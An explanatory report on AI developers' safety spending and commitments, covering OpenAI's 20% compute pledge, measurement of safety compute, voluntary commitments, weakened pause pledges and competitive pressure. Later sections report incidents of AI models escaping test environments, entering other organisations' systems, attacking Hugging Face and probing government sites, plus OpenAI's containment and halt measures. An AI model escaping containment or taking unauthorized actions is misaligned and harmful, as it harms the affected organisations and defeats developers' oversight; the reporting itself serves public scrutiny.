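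The difference is large when a company is growing. OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing power fell sharply. Suppose it had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. Twenty units a year would be 20% of capacity in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, and five units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

The half-dozen people Kahn interviewed said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. They said its regular budget provided far less, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget reviews. The team did publish one paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on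 OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They described relying more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

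Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had shares in OpenAI that they feared losing. But they agreed with each other and with what Leike said under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It seems safe to conclude that the team was short of computing power. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The company had dedicated the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that other teams' work counts. Under the slowest schedule that Kahn's source described, 1% or 2% in the first year would have been on track. A pledge this loose is difficult to break, so outsiders can infer little from it about what the company will spend.

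### Why the figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's 6%, Olson's 3.4% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different totals, and each rests on its own idea of safety. The effect of the definition alone can be large. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for measuring how companies use their chips, give an invented example of a company's books. Serving customers takes 19% of its computing power, research that makes models more capable takes 64%, other research takes 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse take 4%. The rest is idle or serves customers whose conversations feed back into training. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

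| What counts as safety | Total it is a share of | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing power | 4% |
| Safety research | Research computing power | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research and classifier computing power | 11% |

Work that improves both safety and the product is harder to count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard alignment method that also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Anthropic's estimate excludes such mixed work. A company that included it could report a much higher safety share without changing its work.

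Even a consistently measured share can mislead, because it can fall while the total rises. If a developer gives safety 10 of its 100 units of computing power one year and 18 of its 300 units the next, safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, but its total rises by 80%. The share is the better guide if the risk grows with the amount of capability research, while the total is better if a safety problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve.

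No series is long enough to show a trend in spending. Anthropic's estimate of its safety computing covers one week, Olson made one count, and Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic cover one year. The study of published research goes back to 2016 for OpenAI and 2021 for Anthropic, but it measures what companies chose to publish. Anthropic did report a change over time in a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August.

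### Proposals for audited disclosure

Computing power is probably the easiest part of safety investment for an outsider to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chips leave records of what they ran and for how long, whereas a manager can easily relabel a team as safety staff.

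Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used, when it ran and what data or code went into it. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods and an estimated error rate, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities group. An outside auditor would check the result.

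One proposal is for developers to report safety spending first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later somewhere that false reporting carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. Its proponents list several weaknesses, including dishonest executives, computing power rented outside the logged system, and capabilities work disguised as something else. They think the basic scheme would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

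An error of that size may be acceptable for verifying a slowdown, the scheme's main purpose. In the example given, capabilities research falls from around two-thirds of computing power to 20%, a change far too big for the error to explain. But if the error amounts to six percentage points of all computing power, it could exceed the share a company uses for all its safety research. The scheme also does not measure safety research separately, since work that does not advance capabilities may be ordinary product development.

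In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the category's boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as safety research, and they ignore activities that use little computing power. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would undercount safety spending, because much safety work uses little computing power.

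AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and to publish all the code and results from it, with limited exceptions. The publication requirement avoids the problem of defining safety research. A company could still use the share for capabilities research, but its rivals would get the results.

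### Where more safety computing could come from

Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so any increase in safety's share has to come out of the other two. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. These assumed shares are fairly generous to safety, giving it 9% of research computing compared with Anthropic's estimate of 6%. All the risk figures that follow come from simulations.

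Taking chips from customers leaves the pace of research unchanged but gives customers less service. Taking them from capability research slows progress. In the model, the pace depends on the square root of computing power, so halving the research share cuts it to about 71%. The slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of the current level and delays the benefits of the finished technology.

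Whether customers lose less when safety work takes computing power from their service or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips once the most dangerous period of development ends. If customers can use all of the chips immediately, their share of computing power jumps from 45% to 95%, so a delay in reaching that point hurts them more than giving up some service now. If customers can't use the chips, delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some computing power too. In the main version of the model, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

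Timing also matters, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. In the simulation, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting resources from serving customers to safety research, concentrated early, lowers it to 51%. Customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

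Whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on how it is split at the start. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. Once capability research takes more than 64%, taking chips from it hurts customers less than taking chips from their share, even if they could use every chip it frees. Gan also assumes that the decision is made by a regulator that counts only the loss to customers. A company deciding for itself would count its lost revenue if it took chips from customers, and the ground it would lose to rivals if it took them from capability research.

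## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

OpenAI made its 20% pledge alone, but AI developers have also made voluntary commitments together, usually at a government's invitation. These commitments are public promises about safety practices, and breaking them carries no legal penalty in itself. The main ones date from July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026. Research on the 2023 and 2024 commitments shows large differences between companies, but outsiders can't observe much of what the companies promised to do.

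### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

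The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025, but that did not undo the commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the record of all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, and gave the company one point for each indicator with enough evidence.

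The average score was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned every available point, so it was possible to carry out and document most of the commitments.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership itself probably raised their scores slightly, since two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple's low score may be partly because it signed only five months before the cutoff.

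Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This is one of the more important promises because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned about half of the points available to them.

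A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. Companies also have good reason to say little about how they guard their model weights, because the details could help a thief. And some signatories largely do not develop their own models, so the promise was a poor fit for them.

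The method can also err in a company's favor. The researchers used only what companies chose to publish about themselves, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company would control its own score. As a result, a company could earn a point by describing modest work generously. Points are also yes-or-no, so a firm with a small safety team can get the same score for advancing safety research as a firm with a large one.

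The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Anthropic was researching AI safety before July 2023, so it could earn the point for safety research without changing anything. Another indicator is whether a company extended its *existing* bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to cover AI. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing beforehand, or to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

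The wording of the commitments makes it harder to judge whether developers have kept them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither version specifies what evidence would show that a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, tailored to what each company does, and a public report from each signatory after about six months. They note that a separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, adopted some of these ideas.

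### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, and a few more joined later. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a stated risk threshold. Twelve signatories had published a framework by the time of Stelling, Murray and colleagues' (2025) *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had not published one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

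Most signatories therefore published a framework, which is the part of the promise that is easiest to check, but the content of the frameworks is less impressive. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

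These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices already appears in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that any one is impractical, though adopting them all at once might be harder.

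The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance, while the median score was 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analyzing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. If so, the companies have neglected some of the easier work. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

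Loose wording is a bigger obstacle to judging whether companies keep their promises. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework says that the company may consider a pause when a model crosses a threshold, managers can briefly discuss a pause, continue development, and still have kept the promise.

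The thresholds have the same problem. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several also judge risk relative to their competitors. If each company may release a model because a rival's is about as dangerous, the industry can lower its standards without any company breaking its written policy.

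SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. A company can be careful despite having a thin framework, or ignore a good one, so a score of 18% does not mean that it kept 18% of its promises. The study's more useful finding here is that vague wording often makes it difficult for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was making a sensible correction or backing away from its commitment.

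### The AI Safety Index and pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their written policies. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. It also sent all nine a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

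| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The grades are only a rough guide to whether companies keep their word. Some indicators concern promises, including the Seoul commitments. Others measure how a company's models perform on standard safety tests, or whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company could keep every promise and still lose marks for not endorsing the call. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.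 It could not assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this, so the question Wang and colleagues left open for 2024 was still open in 2026.

Pause commitments are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if its risks cannot be reduced enough. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do, and competition was part of the reason for several of the changes. Reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks generally.

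This finding is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. It also agrees with SaferAI's finding, but the two findings are not fully independent because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess the frameworks.

A company that rewrites a pledge before it comes due has not technically broken it. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and it gives outsiders very little protection if the company can drop it at that point. Any employees who joined because of the original policy, or legislators who saw less need for a law because of it, relied on a promise the company could withdraw.

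There is a reasonable case for making the promise conditional, because, as in the two-firm game, a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less cautious company. Anthropic and OpenAI both favor keeping open the option to slow or halt frontier work, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, though, each of these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms all could verify. None of the offers defines what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a company can make one sincerely and never have to act on it.

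The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept the limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

Some of the remaining promises also lack a clear way to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

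Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The timing suggests that the law partly explains this improvement in a practice that began voluntarily.

### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and six companies signed the newest joint promise at the White House on September 29, 2026. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

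Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. Both companies had been among the first to sign in 2023. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes press reports that the idea grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then reportedly circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape.

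The accord has four points. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from everyone involved.

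The language on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended limits.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties and at first no dates.

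The accord is shorter than the 2023 commitments and concentrates on companies that train and deploy frontier models. It also adds an outside check, which the 2023 commitments included only for red-teaming. If the companies keep their word, the internal team and the board committee would fill gaps that SaferAI found in many frameworks. But the public may not learn much, because none of the four points requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Zuckerberg said the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Wang and colleagues considered the lack of public verification the main flaw of the 2023 commitments.

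The dates came on December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
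| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The commitments are loosely worded in places. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has arguably complied. They must hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set them low.

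The consequences for a company that missed a deadline are also unknown, as LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December 2026, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were also among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles on responsible AI after King Charles III invited those involved to a meeting in Scotland. One is that models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and another is that people should always remain in control. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are broad enough that a company could claim to follow nearly all of them already, so they will be even harder to check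 than the 2023 commitments.

### Which promises companies kept best

Of the promises that outsiders can observe, developers have probably best kept the one to publish a safety framework. A framework costs a large developer little to write, and anyone can check whether it exists. Developers have done worst on promises to pause, which the four highest-graded companies in the *AI Safety Index* have all weakened. Keeping such a promise could mean losing months of revenue and a lead over rivals.

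This contrast suggests that cost matters a great deal, as the race models would predict. It is weaker evidence that precision makes a company keep its promises. OpenAI's 20% pledge contained an exact number, yet by most accounts the team received far less. Precision can also encourage a company to abandon a promise. If a policy requires a pause at a clearly defined threshold, a breach would be easy to notice, so a company that expects to reach the threshold has a reason to change the policy first. A company can leave a vague promise in place for years because keeping it requires so little.

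The evidence that public checking helps get promises kept is partly circular. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what they could see, so promises that companies fulfil publicly were bound to score better than those they fulfil in private. The 17% score for protecting model weights may reflect poor security, understandable secrecy or both. There is still good reason to expect public checking to help, since customers, employees and rivals can punish only the breaches they find out about. Testing this properly would require access to the companies' records.

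The December deadlines will be a small test. The commitment to hire an auditor by a fixed date is precise, inexpensive to meet, and easy for an outsider to confirm if the company names the auditor, so all six companies will probably keep it. Giving the auditor enough access to find serious problems, and holding back a profitable model when it finds them, would be much greater sacrifices, and the accord sets no deadline for either.

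## Has competition made developers cut or rush safety work?

By their own accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened safety promises because of competition. There is less evidence that competition has shortened safety testing, and most of it comes from anonymous employees. There is also some evidence against competitive pressure, since both companies slowed some of their own work between August and November 2026, which a company in a race should be reluctant to do.

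### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, in steps called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. In a second version, published in October 2024, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as matching each level of capability with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable.

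Anthropic replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans fall well short of its recommendations for AI that could automate the work of a large, top-level research team. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use it or steal its weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, and public reports that an outside expert reviews. These plans are a substantial investment in safety, but Anthropic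 could carry out all of them and still go ahead with a model that it could not show to be safe.

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors, which it kept in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. None of these commitments covers the situation of most concern in race theory, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

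Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

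These statements are good evidence that competition affected the promise, because Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and it was embarrassing to admit that rivals had changed its policy. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which a rival's carelessness forces it to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise because of competition it expected, so the new text is not evidence that it had already skipped a safeguard.

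### Other explanations for the change

Blaming competitors can also be convenient, because it makes a company's own decision look forced. Anthropic also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. In the 2024 revision, it dropped a trigger for stricter safeguards based on a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently, because it concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require them. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. By 2026 it considered a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, adds that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected.

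A policy from 2023 was bound to contain mistakes, and these reasons plausibly explain why Anthropic stopped specifying controls years in advance. They do not explain why its promise to delay now depends on its rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, based on a general argument about risk and without a fixed list of controls. It could apply the same standard when it is level with its competitors, and the obstacle to doing so is what it would lose by stopping.

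Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure for the change "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it publishes them because safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities",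 and it expects that such work would be hard to prioritize without public goals.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made a smaller change in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

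*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report, interpreted the clause allowing this adjustment as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI did not describe it that way, but the clause makes its safety requirements depend on a competitor's behavior, so competition has some influence on them. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. Under the same update, OpenAI was no longer required to test whether its models could spread political disinformation and would only consider doing so.

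There is a sensible argument for the clause when the danger is misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal protects fewer people, but its customers still have to put up with the filters. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. An AI agent that escapes from one company's computers does additional damage regardless of what other companies have released, so OpenAI's containment is just as useful when a rival's is poor. OpenAI's third condition might rule out weaker safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

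The clause also matters less if the original requirements were loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not yet decided what to do about models that reach Critical, its highest threshold. As with Anthropic, the wording shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to competitors. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was using the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever lowers its requirements this way.

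### Shorter tests and late documents

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back at least to GPT-4o, which, according to later lawsuits, the company hurried to release in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* describes criticism that month of "compressed safety testing" and of OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without its standard safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, until weeks later.

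A company may finish its tests and then take weeks to write them up, so a late document does not prove that the testing was late or poor. Shorter testing is more worrying, but automation could explain it. OpenAI's 2025 framework relied more on automated tests, which can cover in hours what took people weeks. Automation is less helpful for finding problems nobody thought to test for, which people often discover only by using a model for a long time. The reported testing times and the missing report do not show how many problems OpenAI overlooked as a result.

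The most direct account of a company prioritizing speed is a New York Times article from September 29, 2026. The Straits Times version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

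Reporters saw the emails containing the warnings, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, but the claim that nothing changed afterward depends on two people who were not authorized to speak. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the article, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster. The summary doesn't include a denial that executives sent the reply.

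It is less certain that competition caused the rush. The executives reportedly mentioned a release date in their answer, but companies also set release dates for reasons other than competition, such as revenue targets and promises to customers. The link to competitors comes from Joshua Saxe, an executive at Abundant Security, who told the Times that OpenAI seemed more focused on beating its rivals than on protecting its infrastructure. His opinion is informed, but he works outside OpenAI and his company sells AI security.

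Some of the failure may also have been ordinary inattention. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to act on them. Ignoring a warning to meet a deadline is a choice about priorities, while never noticing it may only reflect poor monitoring. Competition could contribute to both by leaving too few people to watch the tests. Outsiders would need OpenAI's staffing records to know whether it did.

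### What people in the industry say

Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders doubt whether companies can reconcile safety with the race to lead in AI. Much of the pressure Mills describes is financial. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that money. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and investors would expect steadily better models to justify those valuations. If either company fell behind, its customers could move to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

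These are good reasons to expect a company to hurry, but they aren't evidence that any particular company cut a specific test. Mills' main critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. He says current employees invite him to give talks and have "conflicted feelings" about their work. An architect at the software company Palantir told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI safely. President Trump has said legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful.

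Leaders and researchers at AI companies acknowledge the pressure. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse. In July, some OpenAI researchers signed a petition to coordinate a slower pace. One of them, Leo Gao, argued that coordination was necessary "to survive", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who profit from building these systems have little reason to exaggerate their own recklessness, but they have some reason to say that only a joint agreement or a law can fix the problem, because that excuses them from acting alone.

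Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. His account is plausible for practices that employees can see and care about, but much less so for dull precautions that recruits never hear of.

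### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers stopped or postponed some of their work while their rivals continued, so competition does not always outweigh caution.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a pause in frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
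| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised security concerns |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI paused training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and again in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists some lasting changes: frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models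 constantly test the barriers around it, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra when it was close to release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the chance that it would take unauthorized actions. A safety framework should produce this kind of decision, and no law required OpenAI to make it.

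On the same day, OpenAI proposed a more general rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star". The proposal goes further than OpenAI's earlier frameworks by asking for a check during training as well as before release, but these were early guidelines that OpenAI could still revise.

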